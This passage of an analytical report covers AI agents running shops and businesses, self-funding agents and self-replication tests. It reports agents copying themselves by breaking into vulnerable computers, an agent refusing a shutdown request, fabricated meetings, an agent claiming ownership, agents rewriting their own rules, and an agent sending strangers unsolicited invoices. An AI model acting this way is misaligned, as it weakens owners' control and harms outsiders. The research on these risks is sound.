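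The forecasts differ partly because their questions are worded differently. AI research is one field, and much of it produces results that a computer can check. "Every" occupation is also a stricter condition than "virtually all" tasks, since a single profession that is hard to automate can delay the date by years. But beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile, and Lifland and colleagues still think AI might do it before 2028, so the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will progress.

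They also had different evidence, because the panel answered months before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest single influence on their new dates. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by a figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. The panel might also have changed its forecasts if it had been polled in November.

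Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In September, with less access, METR (2026) had also judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

The deepest disagreement is about what happens once AI does most AI research. If better AI produces still better AI, a lead in one field could spread to the others within months. Otherwise, each occupation may take years of separate work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards expecting a runaway acceleration after it. He thinks the doubling of speed rules out the claim that a lack of computing power for experiments already limits all progress, though it could still do so later.

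The forecasters' record supports some caution about their dates. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised the figure to about 75%. That is slower than they predicted, but much faster than a date around 2050 suggests. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months also fits the earlier dates better, at least for self-contained work. For jobs that depend on judgement and continuing relationships, the results so far are much more compatible with the later dates.

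Both forecasts are about what agents will be able to do, not when they will replace workers. A bookkeeper whose job an agent could do in 2028 may keep it for years afterward if her employer is slow to change, or may lose it before then if a weaker agent is cheap enough.

### Copies that agents make by themselves

Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers already use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. Their employers pay for every instance. In tests of self-replication, the agent has to set up the copy by itself.

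In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, an early set of tests of self-replication by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. It divided self-replication into 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), starting a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. Models at the time were good at obtaining computing power, for instance through the websites of companies that rent it out. They struggled to set up copies and keep their access to the machines, and none could do every part. The institute warned that an agent that passed every separate task might still fail to combine them.

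A year later, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, tested the whole sequence, in which an agent had to break into another computer on a network and start a working copy of a model there. One version of Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, copied itself in 6–19% of attempts, and another did so in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but they installed copies of Qwen because their own weights are proprietary to Anthropic and OpenAI. The model that an Opus agent installed was therefore weaker than Opus. A copy could then repeat the process on another machine.

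Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that Palisade Research deliberately made the target computers vulnerable. The success rates therefore apply to machines with known weaknesses, and many computers on the open internet are better defended. An agent would also need hardware powerful enough to run the model. Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), a study of small models on household devices, suggests that this hardware requirement is less of an obstacle than it seems. However, a model small enough for a household device can do less paid work than the models that score highest on the Remote Labor Index.

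These results have little bearing on the displacement of workers, because employers can get more agents without self-replication and have good reasons to prefer agents they can instruct, update and switch off. Agents might cost nothing to run on stolen computing power, but five companies hold most of the world's AI chips, and scattered private machines could add only a modest number of less capable instances.

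Self-replication matters more for human influence, because a copy on a stranger's computer may not be acting on anyone's behalf. A customer it cheated would then have nobody to sue, and a court would have nobody it could order to stop the copy. Any earnings would go to no person.

Selection could also work differently among copies that have no principal. In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, the agents that multiplied were cheap and nearly always wrong, and an operator could have prevented this by checking their answers. Nobody would check the work of copies without a principal, so the ones that spread would be those that were good at finding machines to run on and avoiding removal, whether or not they did anything useful.

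Agents that copy themselves would still need a steady supply of computing power, which they would have to steal or buy with their own income. If they stole it, the owner of each machine would have a reason to look for them, and no test described here required an agent to survive such a search for long. The experts Live Science consulted worried more about criminals who use agents to automate known kinds of hacking. Copies of those agents would have a principal, though a hidden one, and might keep running after the police caught him.

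## Trials of shops and companies run by AI for human owners

Since 2025, several companies have had AI agents run small businesses that the companies still own. Running a shop involves things that tests of separate tasks leave out, such as late deliveries, customers who want a discount and staff who need a rota. An agent in these trials also has to keep the business going for months, whereas the agents in Anthropic's Project Deal haggled over belongings that people already had.

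### Project Vend

Anthropic's first shop, in its San Francisco office, was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. An agent nicknamed Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and also acted as its wholesaler, but the agent wasn't told that the wholesaler was Andon Labs.

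The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. The agent quoted prices without checking its costs, and its largest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. Employees had started requesting the cubes after one of them asked for a tungsten cube as a joke. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

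On 31 March 2025 the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then wrote in its notes about a meeting, which never happened, where Anthropic's security team explained the matter as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

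Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a much better second phase. The business rarely had a losing week, and it added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, but it also changed the tools, instructions and procedures over the same months, so the results don't show exactly how much the better models helped.

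Anthropic counts the procedures among the changes that helped most. The agent now had to research a new product's price and delivery time before it answered a customer, which made its prices higher and its delivery estimates more realistic. The stock system always showed what each item had cost, and the agent could collect payment before it ordered. A separate agent for custom clothing and gifts also did well, partly because the first agent could then concentrate on food and drink. Andon Labs also bought a laser etching machine, which made some tungsten cubes profitable, and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts, so some of the improvement was unrelated to models or procedures.

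Adding a manager helped much less than the rule to look up costs, which works regardless of the model's weaknesses. Anthropic set up a "CEO" agent to give the shopkeeper targets and approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the CEO approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that the CEO had many of the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper. A second agent running on the same model is therefore a poor substitute for an independent supervisor.

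Customers could still mislead the agents. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. The shopkeeper offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire. Another employee persuaded it that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control. When Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the system, they talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

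Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was far more positive by June 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as doubting that people could run the vending machine much better than an agent. He estimated that full replacement was two years away for a company like Walmart and five for health care. His company has an interest in this view, since in September it opened a waiting list for Pion, a product that runs other people's businesses. He also told Lichtenberg that agents do best with simple operations. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* had just given one of his agents dozens of orders at once. It lost track of several, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event.

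### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, commissioned a mural and chose the stock, prices and opening hours, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two people. Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works there and guarantees their pay.

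KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported errors in the staff schedule and large, unnecessary orders within two weeks of the shop's opening. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) mentions one of these mistakes. Luna resisted hagglers better than the Project Vend agent had. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes a customer who tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and find out the shop's margins, and failed at both.

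The café opened in Stockholm later the same month, run by an agent called Mona that used Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It was much worse at daily ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson, who works on the café for Andon Labs, suspected that the agent had no record of old orders once they fell outside the text the model can take in at once.

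Mona made other mistakes because it had never seen the café or its street. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then proposed cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. For the seating permit, it sent the police a sketch of the street, which they returned for revision. It also often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. The time that suppliers and police lost doesn't appear in the café's accounts. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that they never agreed to take part in the experiment, and argues that a person should check any action that affects outsiders.

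Neither business has made a profit. Luna predicted one within three months, which Andon Market's founders thought unlikely. By September the store's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and it had taken in far less than it spent on tokens, according to an SFGATE report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that a screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor left in June from a starting 300,000 (about $28,000). That 94% drop overstates the trading losses, because much of the early spending went on one-time setup costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

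The later figures are more worrying because they concern ordinary trading. In its first weeks the café drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day. By November it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the day's revenue, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Thirteen days after its own shop opened, Luna had acknowledged in *On Running a Real Business* that novelty brings people in once and cannot sustain a three-year lease.

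The agent may still cost less than a human manager. If ten customers spend 80 kronor each in a day, the café takes in 800 kronor. Even if the agent used 800 kronor of tokens that day, it would cost less than a Swedish manager's daily pay. But the 800 kronor also has to cover baristas, rent and coffee. The café mainly needs more customers, and a manager that orders the wrong food and cannot see the room is badly placed to attract them. Nobody ran a similar café with a human manager for comparison, and many cafés managed by people also fail.

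### Skyfall AI's three companies

Software businesses suit AI agents better than physical shops do, because they have no shelves to stock. According to Gizmodo, the San Francisco startup Skyfall AI announced in July 2026 that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business, let its agents run much of it, and try to double the business's revenue in six months. NextView, one of Skyfall's investors, said people would sign legal papers, set up the first systems and file taxes, while the AI would handle pricing, growth and operations.

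By November Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses and launched Steve-001, the network of agents that runs them. Since the purchases, monthly revenue had risen 127.7% at one business and fallen 3% at another, while the third was too new to judge. These figures come from Skyfall itself and are reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

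The first figure meets Skyfall's growth target, but percentage growth is a poor measure of a very small business. A business whose monthly revenue rose from $1,000 to $2,277 would have grown by 127.7% and still could not pay one person's wages. Revenue also leaves out the cost of the agents, advertising and human supervision. Another reason for caution is that human players ran a simulated amusement park, which Skyfall published in late 2025, several times better than the leading AI agents did.

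Stanciuc describes how two of Steve's agents got stuck during a routine website update. The growth agent told the engineering agent to publish the update, the engineering agent sent the task straight back, and the exchange kept repeating. One agent lacked the access needed to make the change, and neither treated the job as its own. Nothing in the system forced the loop to end, because each agent could consider its part finished once it had passed the task on.

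Steve eventually changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent, which settles disagreements between agents. This job is narrower than the one Anthropic gave its CEO agent, and probably easier, because any decision is enough to end a loop. By adding the coordinator, the agents also changed who had authority inside the company, and an owner who followed only the monthly revenue could miss such a change.

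### Who owns, decides, works, pays and can stop

| Trial | Who owns it | Who decides | Who does the physical work | Who bears the loss | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic, with Andon Labs as partner | Agents choose stock and prices; a person checks purchases | Staff of both companies | The two companies | The two companies |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Agent chooses stock, prices, hours and staff; people approve large purchases and dismissals | Shop staff | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
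| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Agent orders supplies, hires and directs the baristas; Andon Labs would overrule low pay | Baristas | Andon Labs, plus suppliers and officials who lose time | Andon Labs |
| Skyfall's companies | Skyfall AI | Agents handle daily business; the owner sets direction and approves major decisions | Little to do; people handle legal papers and taxes | Skyfall AI and its investors | Skyfall AI |

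Agents have taken over roles only in the "Who decides" column, and even there they share the decisions with people. At Andon Market, the agent has nearly displaced people in choosing what to sell, since no person picks the candles. It has only partly displaced them in purchasing, because Andon Labs' team still approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Dismissing staff remained a person's role. The café went furthest, because its baristas deal mostly with Mona. A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby helps with the till and technical problems, but she rarely comes.

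People at Andon Labs signed the shop's lease, supplied the money and employ the staff, and the agent, Luna, would have no shop if they withdrew. But Luna told Sherwood News that it was the shop's owner and that it had a "board of advisers" at Andon Labs.

The owners have also used their power. In Stockholm, Andon Labs replaced the model behind Mona, and in San Francisco it intervened over an employee's lateness. During the *Fortune* test, a journalist asked the agent to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. This is no evidence that an agent would resist its owner, because a shop would be useless if its agent closed whenever a customer asked. In all four trials the owners still decided what happened, except that they couldn't ensure the shop or the café made a profit.

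These trials hardly test whether managers lose their jobs to AI. Andon Labs opened new businesses, so nobody had managed them before. Skyfall looked for software companies run by their owners or a handful of staff and contractors, and any workers were to receive a "generous departure package", according to a BetaKit report that Stanciuc cites. An owner who sells chooses to give up her role and is paid for it, but her employees don't choose the sale, and her successor may not hire replacements for them.

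### Working for an agent

Companies usually buy AI to do work for people, but in the shop and the café an agent gives the orders. People carry them out because the agent is not yet connected to a coffee machine. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported that one café worker thought ordinary workers were fairly safe and middle managers should worry.

Mona disclosed in the first line of its job advertisement that an AI was doing the hiring. About 30 people applied, some of them with doctorates or jobs in technology. Mona chose Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years. He dressed up for the video call but heard only a voice. Luna also interviewed with its camera off. Felix Johnson, whom it hired, told *USA Today* that he had been wary because of AI scams. A notice at the start, like Mona's, lets applicants decide whether they want an AI manager before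 they spend time on an interview.

The staff in San Francisco describe Luna as a weak boss. One told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the shop himself while an AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignores an order to check something in the back because that would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to remove a loose coaster from the floor, having mistaken an electrical cover for one in photographs. Still, he called it a "decent manager" and liked its flexibility about time off.

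In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a Stockholm barista said that his pay was good, but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. Somebody has to set the hours of an agent that can run continuously so that its staff get time off. Lukas Petersson said that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, which suggests that a business can meet formal standards and still have this problem.

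Grzelczak also found that his manager changed overnight when Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how they ran the café. Gemini had been easygoing, but GPT-5.5 counted stock down to the box and asked whether anyone had tried to sell cinnamon buns to a table of customers. It usually sided with the staff on small matters. When he asked for a proper sandwich refrigerator, it bought a cheaper cold plate, but it agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance after he explained that they went bad.

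In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, possibly the first person ever fired by an AI. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but no longer had it in memory, and had only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs told Luna to search its records for its rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out.

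Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna moved faster on the replacement, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview and might have been underqualified. Petersson also said that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless in pursuing goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

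Luna's leniency is weak evidence about how agents would treat staff elsewhere. Johnson told Axios that the shop's rent and operations were covered for three years, with no pressure to make a profit, and the employees' pay doesn't depend on sales. A café owner who lived on the income from her café would have more reason to tell her agent to cut hours, and no research company would be reading the agent's messages to the staff.

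## Trials of agents that had to earn their own running costs

Andon Labs kept paying for its café agent's tokens even on days when they cost as much as the café took in. Other developers and researchers have tried to make agents self-funding, meaning that an agent's own income covers its running costs. Self-funding agents would matter for human influence because the simplest way to stop an agent is to stop paying for it, and that would not work on them.

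### Conditions for an agent to fund itself and persist

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would need to keep running without anyone's support. First, its expected income over some period, such as a week, must at least equal its running cost:

expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Failed attempts can turn a profitable job into a loss. An agent that earns $40 for a job and spends $15 on each attempt loses money if it needs more than two attempts.

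Qu and colleagues argue that a line of copies persists when new copies appear faster than people stop the old ones. This second condition depends on the first because copies cost money, and an agent that only breaks even cannot pay for them. Suppose each instance earns $2 a day more than it spends, and a new copy costs $50 to set up. Each instance can then pay for at most one copy every 25 days, so the line dies out unless instances run for more than 25 days on average before somebody stops them or their money runs out.

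Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence:

| Level | What the agent can do | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and carry out long tasks | Its own income: a sponsor pays and can end it by withdrawing access |
| 2 | Hold money and cover its running cost | Independence from its host: whoever controls the server or account can stop it, however rich it is |
| 3 | Survive a shutdown through copies running elsewhere | Adaptability: a new rule or a fall in demand can ruin every copy at once |
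| 4 | Change its methods and code when conditions change | Nothing in the definition, but nobody has yet built one |

Even at level 4 of this scheme, agents pursue a goal that a developer gave them, such as making money. Developers could let each copy keep its earnings, share one wallet with all the copies, or take a cut of each copy's surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A developer who shares a wallet with the copies can still stop them by emptying it.

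The computer scientist Dawn Song and others called fully independent agents a near-term possibility in April 2026. In December, Song still thought that self-replicating agents could soon earn money without human oversight, according to CBS News' *AI agents could soon work, earn money and operate without a boss* (2026).

### OpenLife

In the OpenLife study, Masumori and colleagues intended the six agents to earn enough to cover their own running costs. Each agent started with $600, each call to a model reduced its balance, and it would shut down if the balance reached zero. At first, OpenClaw's periodic wake-up prompt, the heartbeat, woke an agent called sami every five minutes, and sami spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep.

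No agent earned enough to cover its spending. From 9 May 2026, the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day to keep them running. On day 85, in mid-June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by the agent sami. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income that any of the agents earned on its own.

The $600 and the $15 were probably per agent. The agent's post *$600 to Live* (2026) describes the $600 as its own budget for thirty days, and *What $15 a Day Buys You* gives $15 as its own daily limit. If so, one agent's allowance from 9 May to mid-June was about $540. The $5 covered about 1% of that, and less than 0.2% of the allowance for all six agents.

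Sales then picked up. *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*, by samiopenlife, reports that sami had sold eleven volumes for $55 by 12 August. If the allowance stayed the same, that was about 4% of what sami had received since May. *What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (2026) counted six sales by 2 August, so the agent earned $25 in its best ten days, against an allowance of $150. The agent also reports earning $50 from a client in its second week. With that job, its total earnings were about 5% of its budget, including the original $600.

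The agent's own accounts are less reliable than the researchers'. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* puts the agent's budget at $30 a day, twice the researchers' figure, and gives the same spending total as *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* (2026), from four days earlier.

A more flattering version of the story spread on social media, claiming that the researchers walked away, five agents died and sami survived by freelancing. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats this claim but warns readers to check the primary source. That source shows that the researchers never walked away and that their allowance kept the agents running.

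The team also kept adding software, often because an agent had asked for it, and for sami's fourth volume Masumori set up the files, the payment processing and the shop page. The team removed default text that included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, copying or resources, and added text telling the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents' efforts to survive are therefore poor evidence that they would try to survive without such prompting. All this help should have made it easier to earn money, so their low income, if anything, overstates what they could have earned alone.

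### Seven businesses in 72 hours

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a much shorter trial with better-equipped agents. Seven leading models each received a computer, an email address, a bank account with $300 and a way to take card payments. They had 72 hours, and their prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

None of the agents earned anything from outsiders. The only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. Together the agents spent about $360 of their own money, and Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 more on computing. The computing came to about $400 per agent, or $133 a day, nearly nine times OpenLife's allowance. If the agents had paid for it themselves, the average agent would have used up its $300 in a little over two days.

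Several agents turned to mass email, and altogether the seven sent 2,797 emails. One based on Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a forum and offered to rewrite their CVs. One recipient complained of getting about three messages a day. An agent based on Qwen 3.8 offered to audit software projects. When email services blocked it, it sent 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. It had considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". The Grok agent sent another $81 in invoices after reaching its own email limit. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices once it learned of them, so neither agent ran for the full 72 hours.

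Three days is too short to judge a business. New shops often need months to find customers, and these seven attracted 11 genuine visitors in total. If one visitor in fifty bought something, 11 visitors would produce no sale four times out of five. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone wanted the products. It is better evidence that the agents could not find customers quickly, and that computing costs start well before income does. The trial also revealed conduct that would worry any owner, although a prompt that demanded money immediately probably encouraged it.

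The agents also made little use of their ability to work around the clock. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

Bottleneck Labs had earlier given an agent an existing product, a diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. Its report, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, says that in 24 hours the app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) reports the full instructions, which told the agent that the company would close unless revenue and users grew significantly, and that unspent money would count for nothing. The agent therefore had no reason to be careful with money, and its loss of $447 is weak evidence of how it would manage a business it expected to keep.

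*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a stricter trial that Andon Labs ran with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little.

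### Automaton and Spore.fun

Automaton, which Conway Research released as open-source software in February 2026, is designed to reach the highest of the four levels. Its makers describe it in *Automaton* as the first AI that can "earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve" without a human. Each agent has a cryptocurrency wallet, pays for its own computing and can change its own code. An agent that does well can start "child" agents with their own funds, and one that cannot pay for its computing stops running.

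These are claims about the design. SourcePulse, a site that lists software projects, recorded on its *automaton* page that 4,524 users had bookmarked the project by late May, which measures interest rather than earnings. *Position: When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, an analysis of the project by the AI safety group COAI Research, also reports no income. The group objects that an agent short of money has a strong reason to reinterpret its three written rules, the first of which forbids harm, and that the project includes no outside testing. It also thinks current versions probably cannot cause serious harm. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Fortune Cat, an agent on Conway's servers, reports a balance of about $7.61 after more than 230 hours. All of that money could have come from whoever started the agent.

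Spore.fun, which went online in December 2024, is better documented because outsiders studied it. Each agent issued a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency token that people buy mainly in the hope that its price will rise. The agent promoted the token on the social network X and used the proceeds to rent computing power. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. The program shut down agents whose tokens failed.

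*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports a good deal of human intervention in Spore.fun, although Phala, whose team built it and which rents out the servers, advertises that the agents evolve without any. Automated traders bought up new tokens the moment they appeared, and the developers twice rewrote the launch process to protect the next generation. The developers also kept a switch that could shut down any agent. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) reports that people who held a parent agent's token voted on what that agent's offspring would be like.

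The original agent had two offspring, and the next four generations produced 6, 4, 1 and 0 offspring. The average per agent thus rose from two to three, then fell to two thirds, a quarter and zero. By May 2025 all 13 descendants were dead. Spore.fun showed that agents can pay for copies when money is plentiful, but the lineage did not meet the condition for persistence.

The original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. If it could have sold its holdings at that value, it could have paid for years of computing at OpenLife's rate. This is the best-documented case of an agent that covered its costs, but the money came from speculators rather than customers who wanted work done. Hu and Rong report that an earlier chatbot, Truth Terminal, obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and that its associated token briefly reached a value of $1 billion.

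### Smaller experiments

The makers of Product Hunt's *build or die*, a service that gives agents a computer and a wallet, say that 13 of the more than 20 agents launched are no longer running. One spent $11 a day on its model and lasted less than a week. *I am an autonomous AI agent* (2026), a post written by an agent, reports two sales worth $54 in ten weeks.

Other agents were reportedly more successful. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is more than OpenLife's weekly allowance of $105, but they don't give the agent's running cost. In *I gave my AI agent $50*, the owner says his agent earned enough from selling a collection of prompts to buy a $750 computer. The agent made $3.55 on the first day. On the second, the owner's post about the experiment drew more than 200,000 views.

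Much of this income depends on people's curiosity about AI agents. Sami sells essays about being an agent. The agent behind Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* sells a $39 guide to running a business like its own. On its second day, it found another AI that had been selling similar guides for about 200 days with no revenue. Koebler (2026) reports in *Viral AI Agents Are Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* that agents from a project called iLands have begun pitching articles about how nobody will give them money. Copying an agent doesn't help it much in this market, because a struggling agent's diary will attract fewer buyers once there are a thousand like it.

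### Would successful strategies spread by themselves?

If some agents earn more than they spend and use the surplus to start copies that work the same way, their strategies will become more common, and the strategies of agents that go broke will disappear. This is natural selection applied to software. It happens whether or not anyone chooses the result or any agent wants to survive, as long as agents differ, copies inherit the differences, and some differences bring in more money.

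Two Spore.fun agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, diverged within weeks. Adam posted that its offspring should have no features for human interaction, while Eve welcomed people's suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute the split to chance and to the different conversations each agent had stored in memory, not to any intention.

In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine what could happen if an agent's owner died or lost the password to the agent's wallet. The agent would keep trading, and with nobody left to correct it, it would end up doing only what kept its wallet funded. Even bankruptcy might not shut it down for good, since anyone could later add money and restart it. The scenario is deliberately speculative, but the wallets and servers it describes exist.

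The agents in these trials mostly failed to earn the surplus that the argument requires. Sami would have had to earn about 25 times as much from May to August to break even, and the businesses run by Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs all lost money. There are therefore currently almost no agents that can pay for their own copies, so selection among such agents can have little effect. Spore.fun briefly produced a surplus, and selection there favoured agents whose tokens attracted speculators, but it stopped when the speculators moved on.

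This could change for the worse if agents turn to schemes like the unsolicited invoices. The Qwen agent's 50 invoices averaged $247. If two recipients had paid by mistake, the agent would have taken in more than the $400 that an average agent in the trial spent on computing. So the strategy that came closest to covering an agent's costs may have been one that no decent owner would choose. Payment companies would probably have closed the account after a few complaints, but an agent could still profit if it collected the money before they acted. Qu and colleagues fear that agents will drift towards illegal income in this way. They think better training can make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

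Selection can also happen when owners copy their most profitable agents, even if the agents never pay their own running costs. Pilgrim and colleagues, who simulated a market that worked in a similar way, warn that the side effects may be hard to predict.

### What kept the agents from earning

Masumori and colleagues partly blame their agents, which were much better at solving problems they were given than at finding problems they could earn money by solving. They also blame websites, which are designed for human users and require phone numbers or puzzles meant to keep software out. Sami lists five sources of income that failed within forty days. Two publishing sites closed its accounts without explanation, and a third limited its posts. One marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and another had no jobs to offer.

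Banks and other gatekeepers create similar obstacles. A person had to open the accounts for the Running Unattended business. Spore.fun's agents controlled their own wallets but depended on X to advertise their tokens. X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic.

Agents that did not face these barriers still found hardly any customers. Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs gave their agents bank accounts, payment systems and email, and Bottleneck Labs added a browser that could get past the puzzles. The comparison is imperfect because the trials lasted only about three days, but it suggests that access alone is not enough. An agent's caution can also reduce its sales. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service.

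Lack of skill at the work is a less convincing explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which pay $600 on average. If it earned that average on the ones it completed, each attempt would bring in about $248, enough to pay OpenLife's allowance for 16 days. The real figure may be lower, since agents probably succeed more often at small projects. A stronger model also costs more to run. Even so, an agent with a regular supply of such projects might well cover its costs.

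But the index leaves out finding clients. Established freelancers have reviews, past clients and a verified name, and a new agent has none of these. A person could provide them by opening an account, letting an agent do the work and keeping the profit. Agents could cover their costs this way well before any could find clients on their own, and the account holder would still decide how many copies to run.

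## Data on trading, online commerce and employment

Software has long traded in financial markets through accounts held by people or firms, so these markets provide the longest record of machines taking people's places. Most trading programs follow rules that programmers wrote and are much simpler than AI agents, but they place orders without a person approving each one, and a firm can run thousands of programs at once.

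### How software took over trading

Exchanges, brokers and trading firms automated trading in stages. In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange began sending small orders to its floor electronically, a job that messengers had done on foot. Electronic exchanges then took over matching buyers with sellers, which traders in the pits had done with shouts and hand signals. Later, brokers used algorithms to split large orders and time the pieces, and trading firms wrote programs that also chose what to buy and sell.

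Competition left older exchanges little choice but to adopt electronic trading. In 1997 most trading in German government bond futures still took place in person, in the pits of LIFFE, London's futures exchange. A German rival matched orders by computer and charged less. By the end of 1998 LIFFE had lost almost all of this trade, and it closed its trading floor in 2000.

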